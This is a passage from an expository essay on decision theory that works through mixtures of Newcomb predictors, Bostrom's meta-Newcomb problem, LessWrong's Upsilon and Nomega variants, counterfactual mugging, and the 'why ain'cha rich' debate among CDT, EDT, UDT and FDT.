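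Even a little evidence about the predictor the player faces can outweigh the make-up of the group. Suppose the player starts with p at 0.5 and hears that an earlier player took one box from this predictor and found the million. This result is nine times as likely under the standard rule as under the reverse, so p rises to 0.9 and the expected payoff from one-boxing is $639,000 higher than from two-boxing. If only a fifth of predictors followed the standard rule, the same report would raise p to about 0.69, well above the threshold. A report about another predictor in the group would be much weaker evidence.

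### Two predictors without skill

The third constructed example has one predictor that always fills the opaque box and one that never does. A thousand one-boxers and a thousand two-boxers play. The predictor that always fills the box faces 90% of the one-boxers, and the one that never fills it faces 90% of the two-boxers.

| | Always fills the box | Never fills the box | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
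| One-boxers | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Two-boxers | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Average winnings of one-boxers | $1,000,000 | $0 | $900,000 |
| Average winnings of two-boxers | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $101,000 |

In the combined record, r1 and r2 are both 0.9, as they would be for a single skilled predictor. Separate records would reveal the difference, because one predictor filled every box and the other left every box empty.

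The table shows the same reversal as Neal's categories, but his predictor had to sort the players itself, while here something else matches players to predictors. A receptionist might interview the players and decide where to send them, in which case the receptionist is really the predictor and the other two only handle the money. Or the two predictors might work in different towns whose residents happen to have different habits. Each predictor alone has an r1 + r2 of 1, and so would the group if a coin toss assigned the players. The matching adds the other 0.8 to the group's r1 + r2.

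Under EDT, a player who knows only the combined record should one-box. Once she identifies her predictor, she should take both boxes, since she expects that doing so will get her either $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000 or $1,000 rather than nothing. Identifying the predictor therefore violates Neal's condition that a player's other knowledge must not change the accuracy figures.

She has to be very sure which predictor she faces, though. Suppose a clue unrelated to her choice makes her 99% confident that her predictor always fills the box. One-boxing would raise her confidence to 99.9% and two-boxing would lower it to 91.7%, so EDT still favours one-boxing by about $81,000. EDT recommends two-boxing only if the clue makes her about 99.99% confident.

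Her own inclinations might also give her a clue, as the tickle defence of EDT supposes. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger examines mathematical models of deliberation that critics had used against this defence. He argues that, on an adequate account of deliberation, players can break the correlation by examining their own beliefs and desires, and EDT then agrees with CDT. Here, that requires the matching to depend on something the player can notice, which might not be the case if the receptionist used brain scans.

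*Standard and non-standard Newcomb problems* (1987) distinguishes cases by what produces the correlation. In a standard problem, the predictor foresees the choice, while in a non-standard one, the predictor interferes with the choice to make the forecast come true. The article treats examples with a common cause, such as a gene that influences the choice, as equivalent to non-standard problems, and claims that causal and evidential theories, properly qualified, conflict only over standard ones. The receptionist case would then count as genuine prediction, while the case of two towns with different upbringings would look more like a common cause. Both could produce the same 2,000 results, so on this view the player could not tell even from a complete record whether she had a standard problem.

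### Bostrom's meta-Newcomb problem

In all three examples, CDT recommends two-boxing whatever the mixture, because the player's choice cannot affect what is in the box. Bostrom (2001), in *The Meta-Newcomb Problem*, describes a mixture that poses a problem for CDT. A predictor with an excellent record may have already predicted the player's choice and either filled the opaque box or left it empty, as usual. Or it may be waiting to see what she chooses, and will then put in the million only if she took one box. The predictor moves first in about half of such cases, and the player doesn't know whether it has moved yet.

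With only this information, both theories recommend one-boxing. For EDT the problem is a mixture of accuracies, because a predictor that watches the choice is never wrong. If its accuracy when it moves first is 0.9, its overall accuracy is 0.95. For CDT, let m be the player's probability that the predictor is still waiting. One-boxing gains her $999,000 if it is waiting and costs her $1,000 if it has moved, so the expected gain is

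m × $1,000,000 − $1,000.

When m is one half, this is $499,000.

Bostrom then adds a second predictor, the Metapredictor, which has an excellent record of predicting both the player and the first predictor. It tells the player that either she will take both boxes and the first predictor will move afterwards, or she will take only the opaque box and the first predictor has already moved.

EDT easily recommends one-boxing here. Bostrom imagines a "naïve non-causal decision theorist" saying "Piece of cake!" and taking the million. If the player one-boxes, a reliable predictor has already made its forecast and has probably left her the million. If she two-boxes, the predictor will see her do it and she will get $1,000.

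Under CDT, the player's probability m now depends on what she expects herself to do. If she is sure that she will take both boxes, she must conclude that the predictor is waiting, so her choice will determine what goes into the box and one-boxing is better by $999,000. But if she therefore becomes sure that she will one-box, she must conclude that the predictor has already moved, and two-boxing is better by $1,000. If she then expects to two-box, the reasoning repeats. Gallow, in *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*, calls such permissions fickle, because CDT stops permitting an option as soon as the player becomes confident that she will choose it.

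Wolpert and Benford, like Lewis, hold that a forecast made after the choice need not change Newcomb's problem. Timing matters in Bostrom's version only because a predictor that acts after the choice has watched it being made. If Bostrom's predictor instead worked in a sealed room from evidence it had gathered earlier, CDT would recommend two-boxing whatever the Metapredictor said.

The circle also requires an extremely reliable Metapredictor. If its statement is 99% likely to be true whichever way the player chooses, someone certain to one-box should think it 1% likely that the predictor is waiting. Her causal expected gain from one-boxing rather than two-boxing is then $9,000, so she has no reason to change her mind. With the usual prizes, the circle appears only if the statement is more than 99.9% reliable. Bostrom gives no figure, although his argument assumes the statement is true. EDT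 would give the same answer at 99% as at 100%, but CDT's answer depends on the figure.

### Replies to Bostrom

Bostrom's article is two pages long and offers no solution. PhilArchive's *Citations of* page for it lists four works, none mainly about his problem. The most relevant replies treat the problem as one of a class. Spencer's *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism* (2019) lists it among the "unstable" problems that challenge CDT. A problem is stable if some act has the highest causal expected value both before and after the player supposes that she will choose it. In Bostrom's problem, with a perfectly reliable Metapredictor, neither act meets this condition.

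Some causal decision theorists think the theory needs no repair. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* defends the unmodified theory with the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account of deliberation, applying it to a story about a man whose choice of city is evidence that Death awaits him there. On this account, as the player deliberates, she shifts probability towards whichever act currently looks better. In Bostrom's problem this process can settle where m is 0.001. She is then 99.9% sure she will one-box, and the two acts have equal causal value. If her choices followed those odds, she would nearly always leave with the million, so CDT would cost her very little.

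This equilibrium is fragile, however. If she used a random device with the same odds and it came up one-box, she would infer that the predictor had already moved and would again prefer to take both boxes.

Another response adds a rule that the player should choose only ratifiable acts, those that still look best once she expects to choose them. The post *Back to ratificationism?* describes this as popular in the early 1980s and objects that such rules often fail to select an act in the cases they are meant to solve. No act is ratifiable in Bostrom's problem. Spencer describes a version in which the player chooses the act with the highest evidential value when no act is ratifiable. Under this version, the player should two-box in the ordinary problem and one-box in Bostrom's.

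In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells object that this version gives ratifiability infinite weight. They use Skyrms's example of a game with three shells. If a reliable predictor expects the player to choose the first shell, it puts $1 there and nothing under the others. If it expects her to choose the second, it puts $9 there and $10 under the third. The first shell is ratifiable, so the rule ranks it above the second, even though the first would probably yield $1 and the second $9.

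Spencer and Wells use their own example, the Frustrater, which offers the player a choice between an envelope containing $40 and either of two opaque boxes that contain $100 between them. If it forecasts that the player will take one of the boxes, it puts all $100 in the other. If it forecasts the envelope, it puts $50 in each box. The causal values of the two boxes always add up to $100, so at least one is worth $50 or more and causal decision theory never recommends the envelope. But a player who takes either box will probably find it empty, and they think she should take the envelope.

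They explain this by arguing that a theory can guide a choice only if the player can know that some act is best according to the theory, and can still know it on the supposition that she will choose that act. Two-boxing meets this condition in Newcomb's original problem, so they accept CDT's advice there, but neither act meets it in Bostrom's problem. They propose using the most causally detailed kind of expected value that can guide the player. If that turned out to be evidential value, she would one-box.

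The sizes of the possible mistakes also favour one-boxing. Spencer and Wells explain that one-boxers in the ordinary problem are richer because they were lucky enough to choose where there was a million to be had. A two-boxer in Bostrom's problem cannot blame bad luck, because the predictor was waiting and would have given her the million if she had taken one box. Her choice loses her $999,000, while a one-boxer gives up only $1,000.

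Theories of graded ratifiability can take account of this difference because they recommend the act the player would have least reason to abandon once she expected to choose it. Spencer (2023) objects in *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?* that these theories conflict with the platitude that a person may always choose what she knows to be her best option. Gallow disputes the platitude.

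By Pollock's reasoning about the gene, a player facing one of the two predictors without skill should take both boxes, since she would do so if she knew her predictor, whichever it was. That reasoning follows the Sure Thing Principle of the statistician L. J. Savage. Gallow, in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, argues that no plausible stable decision theory satisfies the principle in general.

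Spencer keeps a weaker principle, which is enough for this case. If one act has a better outcome than every other act in every state that the player cannot influence, she must choose it. He denies that she must always reject an act that some other act beats in every such state. In his example, a predictor hides $100 in whichever of two boxes it expects the player not to point to. It correctly predicts 90% of right-handed choices but only 50% of left-handed ones, and pointing with the right hand earns an extra $5. Whichever box she points to, and wherever the money is, she gets $5 more by using her right hand. Yet a right-handed choice yields $15 on average and a left-handed one $50, so Spencer recommends using the left hand. If she could point to only one of the boxes, he would tell her to use her right hand, for the same reason he would tell her to take both of Newcomb's boxes.

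## A predictor who rewards what the player would do with someone else

Under EDT, a player who knows which predictor she faces can ignore the others she might have faced. According to an argument on LessWrong, this can be a mistake, because another predictor might base its payment on what she would do with the one she faces. She would then need to know how likely she had been to meet that other predictor, even if she knew everything about her own.

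### Omega and Upsilon

The argument arose in the comments on *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), a post by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky maintains that rational agents should win. He rejects the charge that Omega rewards irrationality, because Omega pays according to the choice it predicts, however the player arrives at it. He also asks what disposition would suit someone who expects to face a problem like Newcomb's but doesn't know its exact form. One commenter advised two-boxers to adopt a disposition to one-box right away, before Omega appears.

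In June 2010 or later, a user called cousin_it objected to this advice in the comments on *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* by describing a second predictor, Upsilon. Upsilon offers a similar pair of boxes, but its opaque box can hold $2,000,000. It puts the money there only for players who would take one box from Upsilon and both boxes from Omega, so no player can win the large prize from both predictors. Upsilon predicts what a player would do with Omega even if she never meets Omega.

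To compare policies, suppose that Upsilon's other box also holds a visible $1,000 and that both predictors are infallible. The player meets exactly one of them and can tell which.

| Policy | Winnings from Omega | Winnings from Upsilon | Average if equally likely | Average if Omega is three times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box with Omega, two-box with Upsilon | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $500,500 | $750,250 |
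| Two-box with Omega, one-box with Upsilon | $1,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,000,500 | $500,750 |
| One-box with both | $1,000,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $750,000 |
| Two-box with both | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A player who one-boxes with Omega should take both boxes from Upsilon, since Upsilon's opaque box will be empty anyway. A player who two-boxes with Omega should take one box from Upsilon. If o is the probability of meeting Omega and u the probability of meeting Upsilon, one-boxing with Omega belongs to the best policy when

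o × $1,000,000 + u × $1,000 > o × $1,000 + u × $2,000,000.

This requires o to be more than about 2.001 times u. Only the ratio matters, so if each predictor had a one-in-a-trillion chance of appearing, two-boxing with Omega would still be the better policy, although the player would gain almost nothing by having a policy.

According to cousin_it, players therefore cannot take such problems one at a time. They need the right prior over all possible predictors before they meet any. But both predictors are so improbable that the ratio of their probabilities is a "bead jar guess", forum slang for a probability assigned with almost nothing to go on, so cousin_it claims not to know how to act if Omega appeared.

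Upsilon satisfies Yudkowsky's condition, though it may look like a cheat. Its payments depend only on what players choose, not on how they reason. It is unusual only because players would make one of those choices in a meeting that may never happen.

### Whether the player may update

A commenter called toto saw nothing paradoxical in this. If both predictors explain their games truthfully, toto argued, a player can wait until she meets one, then work out the probabilities and maximise her expected winnings. In reply, cousin_it agreed that she can do the arithmetic whenever she likes, but said she must not use the information that Omega exists. They therefore disagree about which probabilities she may use, and the three decision theories answer that question differently.

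EDT and CDT both use the player's current probabilities, so once she has met Omega, the earlier odds of meeting each predictor don't affect what either theory recommends. Under EDT, she is certain to get $1,000,000 if she takes one box and $1,000 if she takes both. Neither figure includes what Upsilon would have paid in a meeting that didn't take place, so EDT recommends one-boxing. CDT recommends two-boxing, as usual. Under both theories, the player can treat Omega as the only predictor if she can identify it and will not meet Upsilon later.

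A later meeting could change what EDT recommends. Suppose the player has met Omega and gives probability v to meeting Upsilon afterwards. One-boxing now is worth $1,000,000 plus v × $1,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 plus v × $2,000,000. EDT recommends two-boxing if v exceeds about 0.49975. But v is an ordinary forecast, which she can base on everything she has learned, including that she has just met Omega.

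In everyday cases, UDT gives the same advice as updating. Someone who sees rain should take an umbrella, however common dry days are, because a policy of taking one when it rains has no effect on dry days. But the player's answer to Omega affects what she wins if she meets Upsilon, so UDT still counts the probability of meeting Upsilon even when she is facing Omega. If the prior makes the two equally likely, UDT recommends taking both of Omega's boxes, which gets her $1,000.

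The policy earns more on average, though it sounds like bad advice. If Omega and Upsilon are equally likely, it is worth $1,000,500. An evidential player would one-box with Omega. If she met Upsilon instead, she would know this about herself, infer that the opaque box was empty and take both boxes, so she would average $500,500. A causal player would two-box with both predictors and win $1,000. When Omega is three times as likely as Upsilon, UDT and EDT lead to the same policy.

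One reply to cousin_it defends updating on the grounds that Omega rewards a choice the player makes knowing that Omega exists, while Upsilon rewards a choice she would make without knowing anything about Upsilon. For every rational player who does well with Upsilon, there is one who does badly with an anti-Upsilon. On this view, a poor result with Upsilon is bad luck and is not evidence against the player's reasoning.

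This is a fair excuse for a player who never thought of Upsilon. It is a weaker excuse for someone who follows UDT and whose prior includes Upsilon, because she can work out the better policy from the odds she already has. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, asked in what sense such a player can update at all. She knew beforehand that she might observe anything, and her plan covered every case, so she uses an observation only to find which part of the plan to carry out.

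Nesov also gave what is probably the best answer to cousin_it, which is that Newcomb's problem as stated contains no Upsilon, so the player need not consider one. The argument is valid only for someone facing a predictor in real life, where nobody can guarantee that there are no Upsilons. In the formula above, Nesov's restriction sets u to zero, and UDT then recommends one-boxing for any positive o. This persuaded cousin_it, who still thought that self-described one-boxers should say which of the two situations they mean.

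The restriction has to apply to the prior. Suppose Omega meets the player and proves to her that no Upsilon exists. The proof lets an evidential player disregard Upsilon, but it makes no difference under UDT if her prior allowed that she might have met Upsilon instead, because what she does now still determines what she would have won in that case.

Some evidence about other predictors does help under UDT. Suppose that either 90% of predictors are Omegas and the rest are Upsilons, or the reverse, and that the player considers the two possibilities equally likely. Without more information, her best policy is to two-box with Omega, for an average of $1,000,500. Now suppose she reads an accurate census of predictors before meeting one, and that Upsilon assumes she has read the same census when it predicts what she would have done with Omega. She can then one-box with Omega if the census reports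 mostly Omegas and two-box with Omega if it reports mostly Upsilons, which raises her average to $1,350,100.

The census is useful because its contents would have been the same whichever predictor she met, so she can use it to adjust her answers to both. Meeting Omega is different because Upsilon pays her for what she would do after that meeting. Under UDT, complete knowledge of the predictor she has met may therefore not be enough, and statistics about the population of predictors can be very valuable.

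### Committing in advance

A causal decision theorist would also compare the odds of meeting each predictor, as UDT does, if she could bind herself before Omega or Upsilon examined her, because her commitment would affect what each of them put in its box. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz distinguishes such a commitment from a choice, because it turns a person's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding again.

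The LessWrong post *Newcomb II* advises against committing so early. A player will almost certainly never meet such a predictor, and a predictor who rewards the opposite commitment seems just as plausible beforehand. The post recommends two-boxing by default and committing to one-box only after hearing of a real Omega and believing it exists.

Waiting for evidence before committing to one-boxing is sensible if the evidence arrives before the forecast, but Upsilon can penalise this policy like any other. Someone who would commit to one-boxing on hearing of a real Omega would one-box with Omega, so Upsilon would leave her box empty.

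### Counterfactual mugging

Before inventing Upsilon, cousin_it had used the same kind of argument against another problem, which Nesov introduced in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega tells the player that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would hand over the $100 after tails. Omega is honest and can predict her answer. She will never meet it again, and nothing else depends on what she does.

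Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and being someone who refuses is worth nothing. After tails, paying simply costs her $100. CDT recommends refusing, because paying has no good effects. EDT agrees, because she already knows how the coin landed and her willingness to pay is no longer evidence of any money to come. If the prior contains only this game, UDT recommends paying.

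A player who knew about the game in advance could sign a contract to pay someone else $1,000 if she refused Omega. Nesov rules this out by having her learn of the game only after the toss. The case is harder than Newcomb's problem for anyone who thinks rational agents should win. A one-boxer collects the million herself, but a player who pays Omega gets nothing in return. Her policy would have benefited her only if the coin had landed the other way.

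Some of Nesov's readers thought the player should refuse to pay, since the coin had landed and her chance of $10,000 had gone. Others imagined the coin landing heads and Omega telling her that she had just missed $10,000 because she would have refused to pay after tails. She would then wish she were the kind of person who pays. They argued that to be that kind of person, she has to pay when the coin lands tails.

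One reader offered a more familiar story. A lottery with a $10,000 prize has two tickets left, at $100 each. The sellers call while the player is out, her neighbour Bob buys one of the tickets for her, and it loses. Bob wants his $100 back. Two commenters thought she should repay him, and one pointed out that the ticket had been worth $5,000 when he bought it.

But she has a lasting relationship with Bob and may want to encourage such favours, so CDT can also recommend repaying him. Another commenter noticed that nothing in the story suggests Bob would have withheld a winning ticket from someone who would not have repaid him for a losing one. Nesov's problem depends on that link.

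### Nomega

In a comment on Nesov's post, a user named Caspian added a predictor called No-mega, or Nomega. It pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega and nothing to anyone who would have paid. It asks for no money and offers no choice. Caspian then imagined a magic box from which Nomega emerges with probability p and Omega with probability 1 − p. The player knows p and can commit to paying or refusing before she opens the box.

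If she commits to paying, her expected gain is (1 − p) × $4,950. If she commits to refusing, it is p × $10,000. When p is one half, paying is worth $2,475 and refusing $5,000. Paying is better only if p is below 4,950/14,950, or about 0.331. (One commenter arrived at 9/29, or about 0.310, after entering Omega's request as $1,000.)

Omega must therefore be at least 2.02 times as probable as Nomega, which is close to the ratio for Upsilon. Both rival predictors offer about twice as much as Omega. Upsilon's prize is double Omega's, and Nomega pays everyone who refuses, whereas Omega pays only after heads.

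Because the player knows p and can bind herself before opening the box, CDT, EDT and UDT all give this answer. If she has had no chance to bind herself and Omega is already asking for her $100, CDT and EDT recommend refusing, while UDT's advice depends on how probable Nomega was.

A LessWrong user raised this difficulty in *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, after reading many claims that UDT pays. If the player updates on meeting Omega, the user asked, why shouldn't she also update on the coin? If she doesn't update on meeting Omega, she should follow the policy that is best under her original prior, and that policy might be to refuse. The table shows the three possibilities, with Omega and Nomega equally likely at the outset.

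| What the player takes for granted | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the predictor or the coin | $2,475 | $5,000 |
| That she has met Omega | $4,950 | $0 |
| That she has met Omega and the coin landed tails | −$100 | $0 |

At these odds, paying is the better choice only if she treats it as certain that she faces Omega but still treats the coin as undecided. If Omega were more than 2.02 times as probable as Nomega, paying would be better even if she treated both the predictor and the coin as uncertain.

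Yudkowsky replied to Caspian that he would have no reason to refuse Omega unless he knew about Nomega. He would therefore win the $10,000 only if Nomega predicted what he would do with that knowledge, but Caspian's Nomega predicts what the player would have done without meeting it. Yudkowsky's reply is enough for a player who has never imagined a Nomega and so cannot give it any weight. Anyone who has read Caspian's comment has imagined one and has to decide how likely it is.

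### Leaving Nomega out of the prior

Someone who thinks UDT should recommend paying could object to Caspian's move by adding a third predictor, which pays $50,000 to people who would pay Omega. If all three predictors were equally likely, paying Omega would be worth about $18,317 and refusing about $3,333. If all such additions were allowed, they could make UDT recommend either choice in the prisoner's dilemma or any other problem, so no thought experiment would have a definite answer under UDT.

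A reply to *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* argues that thought experiments test particular features of a decision theory, so if possible anti-muggers interfere with the test, the person running it should change the experiment to prevent this. Another reply agrees that discussions of such cases normally specify the agent's prior.

This defence explains well what counterfactual mugging is for. Nesov wanted to know whether a decision theory should take into account what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way, and adding Nomega makes the answer harder to see. But the defence also concedes the doubter's point. "UDT pays" means that UDT pays if the prior includes Omega's game and nothing that penalises paying. That does not show what UDT would recommend to someone with a broader prior.

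Problems for CDT and EDT also leave out possibilities. Discussions of Newcomb's problem, for example, ignore the possibility that the boxes are about to catch fire, but a player using either theory can look at the boxes and dismiss it. Under UDT, looking removes a possibility from the calculation only if her present choice makes no difference to what happens in it. Nomega pays her based on this choice, so she can't dismiss Nomega by looking.

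### Opposite predictors that cancel out

Another way to deal with Nomega, proposed by one of Nesov's readers, is to balance it with a MetaOmega, which pays $10,000 if and only if Nomega would have paid nothing. If the two are equally likely, together they add as much to the value of paying as to the value of refusing. Omega's own offer then makes paying better, however improbable Omega is.

In the discussion of Upsilon, cousin_it reports that the user Nisan defended a general version of this idea. Nisan argued that Upsilons and similar creatures must balance out under the universal prior, which assigns lower probability to worlds that require longer computer programs to produce. They continued the argument by email, and neither persuaded the other.

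An honest predictor with the opposite terms would not cancel Omega out. It would ask for $100 after tails, and after heads it would pay $10,000 to someone who would have refused. It announces its terms, so the player can pay Omega, refuse the opposite predictor and profit from both policies. She cannot deal with Nomega separately in this way, because it pays according to what she does with Omega. A false Omega, which announced Omega's terms but followed the opposite ones, would offset the true one. Nesov excludes this case by stipulating that Omega is known to be honest.

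The balance between Nomega and MetaOmega has to be very close if they are common. Let n be the probability of Nomega, m the probability of MetaOmega and o the probability of Omega. Refusing is better when

(n − m) × $10,000 > o × $4,950.

If Nomega and MetaOmega are each about a thousand times as probable as Omega, Nomega needs to be more probable than MetaOmega by only one part in 2,000. A player with no reason to think either more likely can give them equal probabilities, and they then cancel exactly. But if she later finds even a slight reason to think one more likely, it could decide her policy.

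### Whether Nomega is less probable because it is more complex

Complexity could be such a reason, because any description of Nomega has to include the offer Omega makes and so is probably longer than a description of Omega alone. Under the universal prior, each additional bit of program roughly halves the probability. Omega needs to be only 2.02 times as probable as Nomega, so two extra bits would be enough to make paying the better policy. One reply in *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* accepts that a real agent would have a broad prior of this sort, and says the agent would pay because muggers are more likely to exist than anti-muggers.

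A commenter on Nesov's post argues more briefly that seeing Omega is much more probable than seeing Omega while a Nomega also watches and decides what to do. This is true but not quite sufficient, because Nomega could just as well exist where Omega does not. It only has to predict what the player would do if Omega asked.

A large enough payment can also undo the advantage. Nomega adds its probability multiplied by its payment to the value of refusing, and some enormous sums have short descriptions. For example, 10¹⁰⁰ takes hardly more space to write than 10,000. A Nomega that paid $10¹⁰⁰ might be billions of times less probable than Omega and still outweigh it, unless the player's utility has an upper limit.

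A rival predictor can also be defined without reference to Omega. A being that rewards people who never give money to strangers would also reward refusing, and its rule is simple, perhaps simpler than Omega's. A rule that rewards generosity may be just as simple. If so, the player can rule out elaborate rivals because they are complex, but still has to ask whether the simple ones offset each other.

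The user who started that discussion doubted that anyone knows enough to say which policy UDT would choose under a given prior, and therefore questioned how useful the theory is. This is a more serious objection than Nomega itself, because the threshold of 0.331 in the two-predictor game is easy to calculate, while nobody has calculated anything comparable for a prior over every possible predictor.

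### Imaginary gods and Pascal's wager

In the discussion of *In defense of open minded UDT*, one participant raises a similar worry, that UDT with a broad prior will probably fail to learn because something strange in the prior will make it obey arbitrary commands from imaginary gods. Another replies that any Bayesian theory can have this problem. An agent that starts out convinced that a God who otherwise never intervenes will reward people after death for not eating apples would avoid apples all its life, whether or not it used UDT.

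The comparison is accurate for gods who leave no evidence, since an agent that updates would never learn anything that would make it reconsider. Upsilon and Nomega are different because, once Omega has appeared, an agent using EDT can dismiss a rival it might have met instead, while an agent using UDT has to keep counting it. A reasonable prior would solve both problems, as the reply suggests, but an agent using UDT relies on that prior for longer.

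The user Alicorn said that Upsilon was vaguely reminiscent of Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and the possible reward is infinite. According to the many-gods objection, some other god might reward disbelief or punish belief in the wrong god, so the same reasoning would support incompatible ways of life. cousin_it replied that Newcomb's problem should be just as reminiscent of the wager, and that Upsilon corresponds to the wager's refutation.

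When both gods offer infinite rewards, the believer can't use expected value to choose between them, because even a very unlikely god contributes an infinite amount. Omega and Upsilon offer finite sums, so a player who knows their relative probability can calculate which choice is better. If she doesn't know it, she can still calculate how likely one predictor would have to be, relative to the other, to justify each choice.

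The two cases also differ in their evidence. Pascal's argument addresses someone who has not met God. Yudkowsky's Omega has landed on Earth and has been right on all 100 observed occasions, while Upsilon has done nothing. Under EDT, this difference is decisive, and the many-gods objection has little force against one-boxing with a predictor who has such a record. Under UDT with an unrestricted prior, Omega's record only identifies the situation to which the policy applies. How to act in that situation still depends on how probable Omega and Upsilon were before anyone had seen either.

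One of Nesov's readers expected to meet neither Omega nor Nomega but could not rule out meeting fallible human versions of them, and so declined to commit either way. A person could estimate the relative frequency of the human versions by finding out how often the people around her reward those who keep costly bargains and how often they reward those who refuse them. She could then choose a policy on that evidence before she knew which kind of person she would face.

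## Testing decision rules against many predictors

A player in Newcomb's problem chooses once and faces one predictor. People who compare decision theories often ask more broadly which theory serves its followers best across all the problems they might face. The answer depends on what those problems are and how often each occurs, so it may require statistics about predictors even if the player doesn't need them. The best-known argument for one-boxing infers which theory is right from the results of a single problem.

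### The argument from riches

One-boxers ask two-boxers why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, restates a version of this argument by Ahmed and the philosopher Huw Price. They argue that one-boxing is rational because everybody can see beforehand that one-boxers earn more on average. CDT therefore commits its followers to an option that they can foresee will do worse.

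Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, warns against stating this argument in terms of expected returns. The expected return on one-boxing is just its evidential expected value, and causal decision theorists deny that this value makes an act rational. He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation, on which EDT's followers are richer because EDT gives better advice.

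Lewis explains one-boxers' wealth differently in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*. He argues that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million available when they chose, and that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper had reached the same conclusion, that if someone predicts behaviour well and rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will do well.

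Lewis regretfully concluded that one-boxers could consistently reject this moral, even though it seems that a predictor could reward the opposite of rationality, whatever rationality is. Suppose a predictor announces that it will leave a million for players whom it expects to make the choice EDT condemns. If EDT condemns one-boxing, one-boxing becomes a sign of a million, so EDT recommends it after all. The same happens if EDT condemns two-boxing, so the story contradicts itself. An evidential decision theorist, unlike a causal one, can therefore never be sure that the predictor will reward a choice she considers irrational. Lewis called the dispute a standoff, and Bales's *Richness and rationality* (2018) also defends the view that the argument does not settle it.

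In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe, argue about how to compare their choices fairly when the predictor is 90% reliable. Erica compares what each of them would average over many games, which is $900,000 for her and $101,000 for Chloe. Chloe objects that Erica's boxes would hold more money, and wants to compare both choices over the same games. Two-boxing then averages $1,000 more, whichever player's games they use. In the games Erica expects, 90% of the opaque boxes are full, so two-boxing would average $901,000 and one-boxing $900,000. In the games Chloe expects, 10% are full, so the averages would be $101,000 and $100,000.

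Chloe has to revise her rule because of a game in which an 80% reliable predictor hides $100 behind whichever of two doors it predicts the player won't choose. Whichever door the player takes, she averages $20, and she would have averaged $80 over the same games by taking the other door. Both choices are therefore wrong by Chloe's rule. But neither her comparison nor Erica's involves a second kind of predictor.

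### Paying for a choice or for a trait

Wells supports the causal reply with a game called Bluecomb, in which an observer fills the opaque box for players with blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, always takes one box and usually gets $1,000,000, while Green, whose eyes aren't blue, always takes both and usually gets $1,000. Blue is richer but would have done even better by taking both boxes. Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor scans players' brains for a property that one-boxers tend to have. He thinks this property makes one-boxers rich, just as blue eyes make Blue rich.

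Yudkowsky had distinguished such cases in 2008. He imagined one being that rewards people with a certain gene, whatever they choose, and another that rewards people for listing their options in English and picking the last in alphabetical order, but gives nothing to those who pick the same option for another reason. Omega does neither, and anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million. Green, by contrast, could take one box every month and stay poor.

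Wells's brain scan is harder to classify than eye colour. If people with the property the scan detects could easily decide to take both boxes, the predictor would often be wrong about them. An accurate predictor must therefore look for something closely tied to the decision. A causal decision theorist can accept this and still point out that, by the time the player chooses, she can't change the result of the scan any more than she can change her eye colour.

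A reference page called *Fair problem class* turns Yudkowsky's distinction into a definition. A problem is fair if payoffs depend only on the players' choices and policies, and not directly on the algorithm that produces them. For example, a problem that pays $10 to everyone who chooses X is fair, but one that pays only those who choose X because of its place in the alphabet is not.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, rely on this restriction to defend their own theory, functional decision theory (FDT). Under FDT, the player should treat her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and choose the output that would have the best results. An accurate predictor's model of her produces the same output, so she should one-box. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory can do best everywhere, since someone can always punish players for following it. They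 claim only that FDT appears to do better than CDT and EDT when the player's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends solely on her behaviour in the problem she faces. That last condition also excludes Upsilon, which pays players according to what they would do with Omega.

Excluding predictors who pay players according to their decision theory doesn't favour any theory, because it excludes those who reward CDT as well as those who punish it. Counting Newcomb's problem as fair is more controversial. A commenter on the forum post *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argues that the problem is unfair because the predictor punishes people for picking the most useful option, in the causal sense of "useful". Wells also applies a stricter standard, trusting a comparison of wealth only if the players had an equal opportunity to succeed, which one-boxers and two-boxers do not have.

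Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a player controls what she does, even if she doesn't control which decision procedure she has. This is a good reason to distinguish Newcomb's predictor from one that punishes players just for using a particular theory. But it doesn't show that the richest player in a fair problem chose best, and causal decision theorists deny that she did. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of a fair problem need not beg the question, but treating success in fair problems as proof of rationality does.

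The definition also has a gap, which Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT follower and punishes everyone who does what the copy does. The punishment depends only on actions, yet the original always loses. They call this case intuitively unfair but have no general way to exclude it.

### Greene's experiments and the transparent boxes

EDT's followers do not always end up rich, even in problems that most one-boxers would call fair. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, describes a Newcomb problem in which the player can see into both boxes before choosing. The predictor has again put in the million only if it predicted one-boxing.

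Because she can already see what is in the boxes, her choice is no longer evidence about their contents. EDT therefore agrees with CDT that she should take both boxes, whether or not the million is there. An accurate predictor foresees this, so followers of both theories usually leave with $1,000. People who would take one box whatever they saw usually leave with a million, so EDT's followers face the objection that their theory leaves them poorer.

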